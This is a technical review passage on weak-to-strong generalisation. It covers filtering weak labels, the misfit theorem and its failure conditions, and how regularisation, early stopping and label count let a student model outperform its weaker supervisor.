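Choosing a supervisor reliably requires some true labels. Disagreement between two supervisors shows how their errors differ, but not the errors they share. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which only the truth differs, while the supervisors' predictions and the resulting students are the same in both. The first supervisor's student is worse than the supervisor by 1 in one situation and better by 3 in the other. The two situations can't be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data.

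All of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data, so it is not yet known how often this matters in practice. In one set of simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and teaching value was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. The theory covers linear probes trained with squared error, but fine-tuned language models are not linear students. The theory of misfit addresses the separate problem of how to measure the part that a student fails to fit.

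### Removing the errors

An experimenter can also remove wrong labels instead of rearranging them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label was correct, then trained the student only on the highest-scoring labels. The small network needs true labels for training, but these can come from a different dataset in the same format. For general-knowledge questions, for example, it learned from one multiple-choice benchmark and filtered labels for five others.

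Many students trained on filtered labels performed nearly as well as those trained on true labels. On the general-knowledge questions, where 98% of the retained labels were correct, the two groups did not differ significantly in five of eight model pairs, and the students trained on filtered labels did significantly better in one. A one-billion-parameter OLMo2 supervisor scored 43.1% on these questions. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% on filtered ones and 81.2% on true labels.

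Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured recovery starting from the untrained student's score, which was already 73.8%. By that measure, filtering raised recovery from 12% to 96%. PGR starts from the supervisor's score, and filtering raised it only from 83% to 99%. The untrained student would already have had a PGR of 81%, so nearly all the apparent weak-to-strong gain on the unfiltered labels was ability the student had before training.

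The examples that filtering retains have more accurate labels and are also easier. The chess experiments partly separate these two effects. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on either random or trusted puzzles, with either weak labels or the dataset's own answers. The supervisor was Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. The table gives the percentage that each student solved.

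| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Random puzzles, true labels | Trusted puzzles, weak labels | Trusted puzzles, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 |

On random puzzles, the loss from label errors is the difference between the first two columns. It ranged from 0.9 points for the smallest student to 9.3 for the next smallest, with no clear trend. For the largest student, correcting every label added 1.8 points, and using the trusted puzzles instead of random ones, still with true labels, added another 3.7. Most of the benefit of filtering for that student therefore came from the choice of examples. On the trusted puzzles, replacing the weak labels with the dataset's answers did not help. It changed fewer than 5% of the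 labels, and where the two differed, a chess engine often rated the supervisor's move above the dataset's answer.

Easier puzzles alone do not explain the gain from selection. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues sampled random weak labels with the same spread of difficulty as the trusted set, the 1.7B student's score rose from 22.1% to 24.8%, most of the way to the filtered result, but the 14B student's fell from 38.1% to 35.9%. Something else about the trusted examples must have helped the larger students. They found that the trusted examples pushed the student's internal activations in more consistent directions during training, but did not test whether this caused the improvement.

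Filtering helped much less with another model family. With an OLMo2 supervisor, the 13-billion-parameter student solved 38.3% of the puzzles after training on random weak labels, 41.5% after training on filtered ones, and 54.5% after training on true labels. Keeping only the labels a supervisor is likely to get right may remove the examples the student would learn most from.

Even where filtering works, it does not explain weak-to-strong generalisation, because a student that sees hardly any wrong labels has few errors to avoid copying. The result in the first column of the table is more puzzling. The largest student solved 38.1% of the puzzles after learning from the unfiltered labels of a supervisor that solved 6.9%. Averaging could contribute, because chess offers many possible moves. The right move only has to appear in the labels more often than any single wrong one, even if most labels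 are wrong. Elicitation could also contribute. Untrained students scored 0% under the test's rules, so even poor labels may have taught them how to give answers they could already work out. The filtering experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

Agreement between supervisors was a less reliable filter. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only the general-knowledge labels on which two weak models agreed, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student improved from 74.7% to 76.7%, but Qwen3-14B fell from 86.0% to 85.1%. This filter removes an error only when the two supervisors disagree, so errors that both make stay in the training labels.

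### A proposed test with repeated supervisors

The distinction between shared and individual errors suggests a more direct test of averaging. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It keeps the errors that real supervisors make, and asks which of them the student corrects:

1. Divide the true training labels into ten separate samples of equal size. Train one supervisor on each, starting from the same small pretrained model.
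2. Have all ten supervisors label the same pool of new examples and answer the same test questions.
3. Train ten students, each on the labels of one supervisor.
4. For every test question that a student's supervisor gets wrong, count how many of the other nine supervisors also get it wrong. Call the error shared if at least eight of them do and individual if no more than three do. Report the questions in between separately.
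5. Calculate the student's correction rate for each group.

Using the other nine supervisors to classify the errors keeps the student's own supervisor out of the count. If each supervisor were independently wrong on 30% of the questions, an average of 2.7 of the other nine would be wrong on each question by chance, so two or three matching errors are not evidence of a common cause. Eight or more errors would match by chance on about one question in 2,000.

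Suppose a supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, 180 through shared errors and 120 through individual ones, and its student corrects 90 of them. If all 90 are individual errors, the student corrects 75% of the individual errors and none of the shared ones, as we would expect if it only averaged out the peculiarities of one training sample. If it corrects 30% of each kind, it also corrects errors that supervisors of this kind make consistently. Averaging over training samples can't explain that, so the cause must involve some other difference between the models, such as what the larger one learned in pretraining. The overall correction rate is the same in both cases, and so is the PGR if the student keeps the same number of the supervisor's right answers.

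The main difficulty is that shared errors tend to fall on harder questions, so a student may fail to correct them because it doesn't know the answers, not because it has copied its supervisor. The experimenter should therefore compare only questions that the ceiling model gets right, matched for that model's confidence. The fresh-copy baseline also helps, because if the copy of the small model corrects individual errors as often as the strong student does, those corrections do not require a stronger model.

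In a second arm of the experiment, each example's training label comes from one of the ten supervisors, picked at random. Average label accuracy stays the same and shared errors remain, but individual errors no longer follow a single supervisor's rule. If students trained on this mixture do better than students with one supervisor, the single-supervisor students must have been learning some of the individual errors. If the results are equal, the single-supervisor students were probably already averaging those errors out, or there were too few of them to matter. A majority vote of the ten supervisors would be a useful extra comparison, but not a matched test, because it raises label accuracy.

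The split also depends on how the supervisors differ. Overlapping samples make errors look more shared than they are, and supervisors that differ only in their random seed would show only the variation due to the training run. Ten supervisors built on one pretrained model also share that model's weaknesses. Repeating the test with supervisors from a second model family would show which of the shared errors come from the first model and which from the questions.

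## Measuring what the student fails to fit

Changing the weak labels shows which kinds of error a student copies. An experimenter can also leave the labels unchanged and measure the misfit, which is the trained student's loss against the weak labels on fresh examples. This requires no true labels, and under certain conditions the student's gain (the supervisor's error minus the student's) is at least as large as the misfit.

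### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved this in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for regression tasks with squared-error loss. In their setup, the student keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only a simple function of them.

We can picture every possible function as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The functions that the student can express form a region. Training on the weak labels moves the student to the point in this region nearest to the supervisor, called the projection of the supervisor onto the region.

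The theorem requires the region to contain the truth and to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear functions of fixed features form a convex region, because a weighted average of two linear functions is also linear.

Write t for the truth, w for the weak supervisor and s for the trained student, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the average product of a and b over all examples. Then:

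‖w − t‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − t‖² + 2⟨w − s, s − t⟩

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side consists of the misfit, the student's error and a cross term. The theorem follows if the cross term cannot be negative.

To check this, move the student a small fraction λ of the way from s towards t. The region is convex and contains both points, so the student can express the new function. Its loss on the weak labels is:

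misfit + 2λ⟨w − s, s − t⟩ + λ²‖s − t‖²

When λ is very small, the last term is negligible. If the product in the middle were negative, the move would reduce the loss, but s already has the lowest loss in the region. The product must therefore be zero or positive, so:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the student can express every linear function of its features, it can also move in the opposite direction, so the product must be exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit.

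In an invented example, three numbers describe each function, and the distance between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The truth is (2, 1, 0) and the supervisor is (1, 1, 2). The student can choose the first two numbers, but its third is always 0, so the closest it can get to the supervisor is (1, 1, 0).

- Supervisor error: (1 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² + (2 − 0)² = 5
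- Misfit: (1 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² + (0 − 2)² = 4
- Student error: (1 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 1

The student copies the supervisor's error in the first number but cannot copy the one in the third. If the student can choose all three numbers, it becomes (1, 1, 2), an exact copy of the supervisor. The misfit is then 0, the student's error is 5 and there is no gain. The larger set of functions still contains the truth, but fitting the weak labels no longer brings the student closer to it than the supervisor is.

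### What fails without each assumption

If the student cannot express the truth, it can have a large misfit and still do worse than the supervisor. Suppose the third number of the truth is 3 instead of 0 and everything else is unchanged. The restricted student is still (1, 1, 0) and the misfit is still 4, but the supervisor's error is now 2 and the student's is 10. The student's error is larger because it discarded the supervisor's third number, which was partly right.

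For linear students, a formula from Li and Cai gives the exact correction:

gain = misfit − 2⟨t, w − s⟩

In the changed example, this is 4 − 2 × (3 × 2) = −8. Because the correction depends on the truth, Li and Cai's two indistinguishable situations can both have a misfit of 1, even though one produces a loss and the other a gain.

Without convexity, the available function nearest to the supervisor may lie on the side away from the truth. Suppose the truth is 0, the supervisor predicts 3, and the student can predict only 0 or 5. Training selects 5 because it is closer to 3. The supervisor's squared error is 9 and the squared misfit is 4, so the theorem would limit the student's squared error to 5. The student's squared error is 25.

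The theorem also assumes that training finds the best fit to the supervisor over all possible examples. Charikar and colleagues proved a second version for a finite number of weak labels and a student that can only approximate the truth. It adds error terms to the bound, and the terms due to limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving them takes sixteen times as many labels, so the bound may be uninformative for a small dataset.

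### Extending the theorem to classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. The family includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on the model being trained. For a yes/no question, the KL divergence between two probabilities of yes, a and b, is:

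KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The order of the arguments matters because KL(a, b) and KL(b, a) usually differ. Ordinary training on weak labels minimises KL(supervisor, student), but the theorem requires the student to minimise KL(student, supervisor).

Suppose a student cannot tell two questions apart and has to give both the same probability of yes. The supervisor gives 90% for one and 50% for the other, and the true probability is 80% for both. Training in the reversed order averages the supervisor's log-odds and produces a student that predicts 75%. The average divergence from the truth is 0.119 for the supervisor and 0.007 for the student, so the gain is 0.112, which exactly equals the misfit. Ordinary training produces a student that predicts 70%. This student also beats the supervisor, but its gain of 0.093 is smaller than its misfit of 0.102, so the guarantee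 fails.

Another difficulty is that linear classifiers do not form a convex set. Each one turns a weighted sum into a probability, and the average of two is not generally a classifier of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore trained a weighted average of k classifiers on the student's features. This adds an error term to the bound, and the term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k as k grows.

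Even then, the theorem concerns loss and not accuracy. A student can improve its probabilities without changing a single answer from wrong to right.

A weaker result holds even if convexity fails and the student cannot express the truth. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's KL error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. The student's error therefore equals the supervisor's when there is no misfit, and may be much lower or much higher when the misfit is large.

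### Averaging over possible supervisors

The projection argument takes one fixed supervisor. A different training sample would have produced a different supervisor, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, used this variation to remove the assumptions about convexity and the truth. Their result for squared error, averaged over supervisors and training runs, is:

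student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + residual

The residual depends on the posterior mean teacher, which is the average of the predictions of all supervisors whose labels could have led to this student, weighted by how likely each supervisor is. The residual is twice the square root of the student's error, multiplied by the square root of the student's average squared distance from this mean. If the student matches the mean exactly, the residual is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

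A small set of labels may not be enough to identify which of many similar supervisors produced it. The student's best prediction is then the average of those supervisors' predictions, which removes some of what is peculiar to any one supervisor but keeps the errors they all share.

Xu and colleagues worked out one case in full. The supervisor is linear, and the student is a random-feature model, a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the output layer is trained. As the student becomes much wider than the supervisor, the misfit approaches:

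B × (1 − number of weak labels / number of supervisor inputs)

Here B measures how much the supervisors vary, and there are fewer labels than inputs. With half as many labels as inputs, the misfit settles at half of B. Greater width reduces the misfit, but the shortage of labels keeps it above zero.

The example is a special case because the part of the output that all supervisors share stays bounded as the number of inputs grows, so nearly all of the supervisor's output is random variation. The student gains by reproducing only some of that variation. A substantial part of a useful supervisor's output is correct, so the size of the gain could be quite different.

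Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that variation between supervisors accounted for only a minor part of the students' loss. They fine-tuned several copies of a small model on separate parts of a dataset of product reviews, then trained larger GPT-2 and Qwen students on either one copy's labels or the copies' combined predictions. Students trained on the combined predictions had consistently lower test loss, mainly because their variance was lower. However, most of the students' loss came from bias, the systematic part that remains after averaging over training runs. Larger students had less bias, and for them the difference between learning from one supervisor and from several was smaller.

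The theory also favours confident students and the reversed order of training that Mulgund and Pabbaraju used. Xu and colleagues tested reversing the loss on six pairs of models. It raised accuracy for all six on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences between assistant answers, but for only one on CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless answers.

### How well misfit predicted the gain

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks. They pretrained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on ten tasks, froze their features and had the smaller network supervise the larger one on 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. Adding a nonlinear function to the output made the set of functions non-convex, but the gain and the misfit stayed close.

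They then swapped the two networks, so that the better one supervised the worse one. Misfit now matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same happened with the original arrangement when they cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each. The two-layer network then had the better features, although the eight-layer network could express more functions. An experimenter who sees a large misfit therefore needs separate evidence that the student's features suit the task.

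On real data, the bound failed more often. Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, as the student and eight much smaller models as supervisors. For lipophilicity (how readily a substance dissolves in fat), the supervisor's error minus the misfit should have been an upper limit on the student's error. All eight students exceeded it on average. The best student had an error of 1.071, above its limit of 0.897. For solubility, four of the eight limits were negative, but a squared error can't be negative. The additional error terms were evidently too large to ignore.

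The limits were still somewhat useful for ranking supervisors. The supervisor with the lowest limit produced the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, its student had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student. The practical benefit is small, because calculating the limit requires measuring the supervisor's error against the true labels, which could be used to score the students directly.

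Mulgund and Pabbaraju found a similar pattern in classification. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger versions on four language datasets, training only the output classifiers. As the students grew, misfit rose and test loss fell on every dataset. However, misfit was consistently larger than the gain, and even students trained on the true labels kept a considerable loss, so they could not express the true labels. Misfit and gain matched more closely when the researchers replaced the true labels with the best strong model's predictions. The theorem more or less guarantees this, because the student can express that target by construction. The closer match confirms that the training worked as intended, but it does not show that the students improved on the real task because they were unable to copy errors.

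### Why larger students might copy fewer errors

A student that can express every function a smaller student can, and more, should have less misfit, because the nearest point in a region cannot be further away than the nearest point in a part of that region.

In the 2023 language experiments, however, larger students copied fewer errors. The trend also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of counting answers. They did not stop training early, so early stopping (discussed in the next section) cannot explain the trend.

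This would contradict the theorem only if the conditions behind the prediction held, and two of them probably did not. Each model had learned its own features in pretraining, so the larger model was not the smaller one with extra features added. A mid-sized model's features may also be better suited to reproducing a small model's mistakes than a very large model's features are. In the SciQ test, where the students did have all their supervisors' features, they copied many of the supervisors' errors.

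The other condition is enough data and training. With limited fine-tuning, the student learns whatever its features make easiest, and for a very capable model that may be the right answer. Burns and colleagues limited their conclusion to fine-tuning with relatively little data. They also cited earlier studies of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which students had trouble matching their teachers despite having enough capacity.

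The theorem is therefore consistent with the observation but does not explain it. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could give small and large students many more weak labels and train both until their fit stops improving. If the large student's misfit falls below the small one's, limited data or training caused the original trend. If it stays higher, the models' features are the more likely cause.

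### Whether copying returns for a strong enough student

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gain must eventually disappear. As the gap between the models grows, a student with enough weak labels should learn to predict the supervisor, mistakes included. If the gain depends on the student being unable to do this, it would disappear once the student became very capable.

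The post also explains why this point may be far off. Suppose a weak model gives equal probability to the hypotheses that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If an experimenter samples each label separately from this model, the labels look like fair coin flips. A stronger model that contains both hypotheses and others may still lack the hypothesis of a fair coin, and so be unable to imitate the labels. A commenter objected that a model holding either hypothesis would produce all heads or all tails. The post acknowledges that separate sampling is a drastic simplification, but the example does show that having more hypotheses is not enough to let a model copy the labels.

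According to the post, the student should copy the weak model more easily if it saw many of that model's outputs in pretraining. The post proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels, so that each additional label counts for less and the student never receives enough evidence to imitate the supervisor. It reports no experiment with this method.

Some evidence suggests that copying returns with more data. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, a large study of distillation in language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that additional teacher-labelled examples eventually caused overfitting to the teacher and pushed the gain towards zero, even when the student had much greater capacity. The 2023 experiments showed the opposite trend, but they varied the size of the student, not the supply of labels. The objection is convincing for a student with unlimited labels, but it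 doesn't establish how many labels a particular student needs before it starts to copy.

### A procedure for measuring misfit

Disagreement measured after a short fine-tuning run is often large but unrelated to the theorem's misfit. In the three-number example, suppose the student can choose all three numbers, starts at (0, 0, 0) and is trained in a straight line towards the supervisor at (1, 1, 2). The student can reproduce every supervisor error, so the theorem's misfit is zero, but it still disagrees with the supervisor if training stops early.

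| Share of training completed | Measured misfit | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 3.38 | 3.88 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 3.88 | 1.13 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The untrained student has the largest misfit and no gain. Misfit overstates the gain early in training and understates it later. The two happen to agree at the halfway point, so a single measurement there would seem to confirm the theorem.

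Li and Cai's analysis explains the discrepancy. A student that is only partly trained, or trained with a penalty on large weights, is not a projection of its supervisor, and its error has an extra term that depends on how the supervisor's mistakes line up with what the student has not yet learned. Halfway through training in the example, a student trained on true labels would have an error of 1.25. The supervisor's mistakes add another 1.25 and the extra term adds 1, for a total of 3.5. If the supervisor made different mistakes, the extra term could be negative and partly make up for the incomplete training.

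The following procedure is a proposal for separating the theorem's misfit from these other sources:

1. Freeze the strong model and fit a linear output to the supervisor's probabilities with squared error and no penalty. The set of functions is then convex, and the experimenter can solve for the best fit directly instead of training step by step.
2. Measure the loss on the weak labels used for fitting and on fresh weak labels. The fresh loss is the measured misfit.
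3. Double the number of weak labels repeatedly until the fresh loss stops falling. Use many more labels than features, because a student with more features than labels can usually fit its training labels perfectly and still disagree with the supervisor on new examples.
4. Increase the student's capacity by adding features to those it already has, for example from 100 to 300 to 1,000. Compare different pretrained models only after this, since their features are not nested.
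5. Fit the same kind of output to true labels to see how closely the student can express the truth. Use a separate labelled sample to estimate the correction 2⟨t, w − s⟩, and compare the corrected misfit with the measured gain.

Full fine-tuning has no direct solution, so the experimenter has to train until the loss on the weak labels levels off, then repeat the run with other learning rates and starting points. A training loss that is still falling indicates unfinished training. If the training loss is low but the loss on fresh examples is much higher and falls as labels are added, the cause is limited data. If both losses settle at about the same level and neither more labels nor more training reduces them, what remains is the kind of misfit the theorem describes. In full fine-tuning, this pattern could also mean that the optimiser is stuck, so the linear version should come first.

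## Changing regularisation, training length and the number of weak labels

The misfit theorem assumes that the student fits its labels as closely as its features allow. In practice, a penalty on large weights, a short training run or a shortage of labels often prevents this. Any of these limits can produce a gain, even when the student has had no pretraining and uses the same features as its supervisor. Experimenters can also test these limits easily, because varying them doesn't require replacing either model.

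### A gain from shrinkage alone

Suppose the task is to estimate a single coefficient whose true value is 1. The supervisor's estimate is right on average but varies between training samples with a variance of 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0.5. The student multiplies that estimate by a number s. Its expected error has one part from shrinking the true value and another from the supervisor's remaining variation:

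student error = (1 − s)² + 0.5s²

At s = 1 the student copies its supervisor and has an error of 0.5. At s = 2/3 the two parts are 0.11 and 0.22, and the total falls to 0.33, the lowest possible. The student has a lower error than its supervisor at any s between 1/3 and 1. It does this without better information, because reducing the noise lowers the error by more than losing some of the signal raises it.

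If the supervisor had already multiplied its own estimate by 2/3, its error would be 0.33 and this gain would disappear. Further shrinkage would increase the error. If the supervisor had instead halved its estimate, its error would be 0.375, and the student could improve on it only by enlarging the estimate, which a penalty on large weights cannot do.

Shrinking every score by the same factor does not correct any yes/no answers, because a positive score stays positive. Accuracy rises only if the student shrinks the supervisor's errors more than it shrinks the true pattern. An experimenter who changes regularisation should therefore report both accuracy and loss.

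### Penalties in the supervisor and the student

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when this kind of gain occurs in ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. Their supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and their student learns from the supervisor's predictions on fresh examples. Both are linear models with the same features, which are independent and vary equally. If the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, the supervisor's best penalty is:

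best supervisor penalty = noise variance × number of features / number of true labels

In this setting, the student cannot outperform a supervisor with this penalty or a larger one, whatever penalty the student uses. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the student can compensate with its own. When there are more weak labels than features, any small enough student penalty produces a gain. When there are fewer, the student loses part of what the supervisor learned, so a gain is possible only in some cases, and the student's penalty may have to exceed a minimum.

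One of their simulations used 500 features, 2,000 true labels, 2,000 weak labels and a noise variance of 1. With these values, the best penalty for the supervisor is 0.25. The errors below come from their formulas and exclude the noise in the true labels. The student's penalty is fixed at 0.23, which is about the best choice when the supervisor is unpenalised.

| Supervisor penalty | Supervisor error | Student error |
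|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.263 |
| 0.25 | 0.236 | 0.280 |

The same student penalty helps in one case and hurts in the other. Even where it helps, the student does worse than a well-tuned supervisor would. The gain also appears only in squared error. Because the features have equal variance, the student's weights are on average a scaled-down copy of the supervisor's, with some random deviation, so a classifier built on them would be no more accurate than one built on the supervisor's weights.

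Moniri and Hassani's other linear mechanism works even when the supervisor has the best possible penalty. The student's penalty is much lighter in one direction, which is correlated with the truth. The extra benefit grows with the square of the correlation. In the example above, if the direction is exactly right and the penalty in all other directions is very heavy, the error falls from 0.236 to 0.056. This mechanism can change the student's answers as well as their scale, so it can also improve accuracy.

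Moniri and Hassani suggest that such a penalty might come from a real student's architecture or pretraining. They also describe a nonlinear mechanism in which a pretrained student adds an easy skill from its supervisor to a hard one it already has, but this mechanism depends on the two models' internal representations.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Early stopping can favour the truth without an explicit penalty, because gradient training learns some patterns faster than others. In the invented example below, the supervisor's output is the true pattern plus an erroneous pattern half its size, so its squared error is 0.25. The student can express both patterns but learns the true one ten times as fast.

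| Training time | True pattern learned | Error pattern learned | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 0.138 |
| 3 | 95% | 26% | 0.019 |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 0.100 |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 0.226 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0.250 |

At time 3 the student's error is less than a tenth of its supervisor's. With unlimited training the student copies its supervisor exactly, so the gain is zero. Stopping early helps only because the student learns the truth faster than it learns the supervisor's error. If the order were reversed, a student stopped early would have learned most of the error and little of the truth.

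In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved that a random-feature student with many units can outperform a teacher with few if the student's training stops at the right time. The teacher is as good as its width allows, so its errors come from its small size and not from noisy labels. Neither model is pretrained, although Yao and colleagues (2026) consider pretraining decisive in large language models.

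Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student's error cannot fall below roughly the square of the teacher's error, when both are measured as a share of the target's squared size. A teacher with an error of 10% could at best produce a student with an error of about 1%.

The reason is easiest to see when the target is a single pattern. A teacher that is the closest possible match, with an error of 0.10, reproduces 0.9 of the pattern. The missing tenth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to its error, and unrelated patterns contribute the other 0.09. A student that learns only the target pattern avoids the 0.09, but its error stays at 0.01 because its labels contain only 0.9 of the pattern. Moniri and Hassani's supervisor had an error of 0.236, so the same calculation gives its student an error of 0.236² = 0.056. This limit applies to students that start from zero. A pretrained student may already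 have part of what the labels lack.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* adds formulas for the error of an infinitely wide student at every stopping time. The error is the sum of a bias and a variance. During training, the bias falls as the student learns the target, and the variance rises as it learns the peculiarities of its teacher. The best time to stop is when the two are about equal. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error rises to the teacher's.

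The paper also shows that stopping training at the right time can reach the squared limit. Its theorem covers networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, when the target is made of patterns of a single degree of complexity. For example, with 100 inputs, a quadratic target and a teacher with a million units, the teacher's error is on the order of 1% and the best student's is on the order of 0.01%, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes without proof that the ReLU features behave statistically like Gaussian ones, although simulations agree closely with the formulas.

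The gain can be smaller when the target mixes simple and complex patterns. With 100 inputs, a quadratic pattern takes on the order of 100 times as long to learn as a linear one. By the time the student has learned the complex part of the target, it has also learned the teacher's mistakes about the simple part, so no single stopping time suits both parts.

These teachers are perfectly tuned, yet their students still outperform them. In Moniri and Hassani's basic setting, a student can't outperform a well-tuned teacher, because the features all vary equally and nothing makes the student learn the truth faster than the teacher's errors. Random-feature networks, however, learn simple patterns first, and much of the teacher's error lies in complex ones.

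### How the number of weak labels matters

A shortage of labels can have the same effect, which is how the student in Zeinalpour and Najafi's proof beats a supervisor of the same kind. Both models train until they fit their labels exactly. When there are fewer labels than features, many sets of weights fit equally well, and training gives the student the smallest set. This set is the supervisor's weights with some directions partly missing, because the student's examples did not cover those directions.

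When there are fewer labels (m) than features (p), the student keeps an average of m/p of the supervisor's weights across all directions, and more in the directions where the examples vary most. If the supervisor is more reliable in those directions, the student loses a larger share of the supervisor's errors than of its correct signal. With at least as many labels as features, the student copies the supervisor exactly.

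This mechanism also depends on some features varying more than others. If they all varied equally, the student would lose the same share in every direction, and it could not beat any supervisor better than always predicting zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 true labels. The i-th feature had variance i^(−α), so variance falls faster from one feature to the next when α is larger. The table shows where the student did better than its supervisor.

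| α | Noise variance | Numbers of weak labels that gave a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | From about 18 up to 400 |
| 1.8 | 2 | Any number below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | From about 39 up to 400 |
| 2.2 | 2 | One or two, and from about 30 up to 400 |

In every case the gain shrinks to zero as the number of labels approaches 400. The best number is therefore intermediate, but a wide range gives some gain. The last row has two separate ranges with a gain. The supervisor's labels in that row are so noisy that a student with only one or two examples does better by discarding nearly everything. A few more examples then restore error faster than they restore correct information.

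Zeinalpour and Najafi also trained Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature student to completion instead of stopping it early. The number of labels or the student's width, whichever is smaller, then limits what the student copies and so determines how much teacher error it filters out. In one of their settings, 20 of 400 inputs carry the signal, the teacher has 16 random features and the student has 320. Their formulas predict a gain between about 45 and 143 labels, none from there to about 649, and a gain again for any larger number. The range without a gain includes 320 labels, where the student has as many labels as features and its fit becomes unstable.

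Adding labels beyond 649 does no harm because a student with 320 features cannot reproduce every function of 400 inputs. If it had more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, it would copy its teacher exactly. The effect of adding many labels therefore depends on whether the student can express its teacher, which is also the condition that matters in the misfit theorem.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence from language models. As the teacher-labelled text increased from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (pieces of words), the loss of a student larger than its teacher eventually rose again until it matched the teacher's.

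Zeinalpour and Najafi take this as support for the upper end of their range, where extra labels remove the gain. The match in shape is weaker support than it seems. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the end point to the larger student's ability to express its teacher, but note that this does not explain why the student was ever better. Also, more text usually means more training steps, so a shortage of labels and a short training run would produce similar curves.

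### What longer training does to language models

The 2023 experiments suggest that short training matters most when the student is much larger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was only slightly larger, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. When it was much larger, accuracy often peaked and then fell before the student had completed one pass through the data. Since the student had not yet seen any example twice, it must have learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new examples rather than simply memorising individual labels.

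Stopping at the true peak added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling, compared with about 15 on the language tasks. The students outperformed their supervisors even without it, so a well-chosen stopping point was not the only source of the gain. Limited data and few passes over it could still explain part of the rest. Oh and colleagues likewise found that, with a finite number of examples, a gain does not always require early stopping.

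A later experiment trained students for longer. In their 2025 paper relating the student's KL error to its misfit, Yao and colleagues warned that reducing the misfit also lowers the largest possible improvement. That maximum is proportional to the square root of the misfit, so it halves each time training cuts the misfit to a quarter.

One experiment varied the number of training passes on CAI-Harmless, using 4,000 examples each for training on true labels, weak supervision and testing. Pythia models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters were trained on labels from a 70-million-parameter Pythia supervisor, and three larger GPT-2 models were trained on labels from the smallest one. The students' accuracy fell as the number of passes increased. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%.

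GPT-2-XL became less accurate than its supervisor, which copying alone would not explain. It probably also overfitted to the examples it saw, so that on new questions it neither gave the right answer nor matched the supervisor. Longer training did, however, improve the students' calibration, the match between their stated confidence and how often they were right. The small supervisors were better calibrated than the larger models, and the students became more like them in this respect too. Choosing when to stop by calibration would therefore have meant training for longer than choosing by accuracy.

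### The confidence loss

The confidence loss is a more direct way to keep a student from copying. For a yes/no task, the extra term that Burns and colleagues added is equivalent to replacing the weak label with a blend:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the weak label gives a 20% probability of yes, but the student currently answers yes. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 60%. This target makes the student less confident than a target of 100% would, but it still favours yes. At α = 0.5 or above, no weak label can move an example's target to the other side of 50% from the student's answer.

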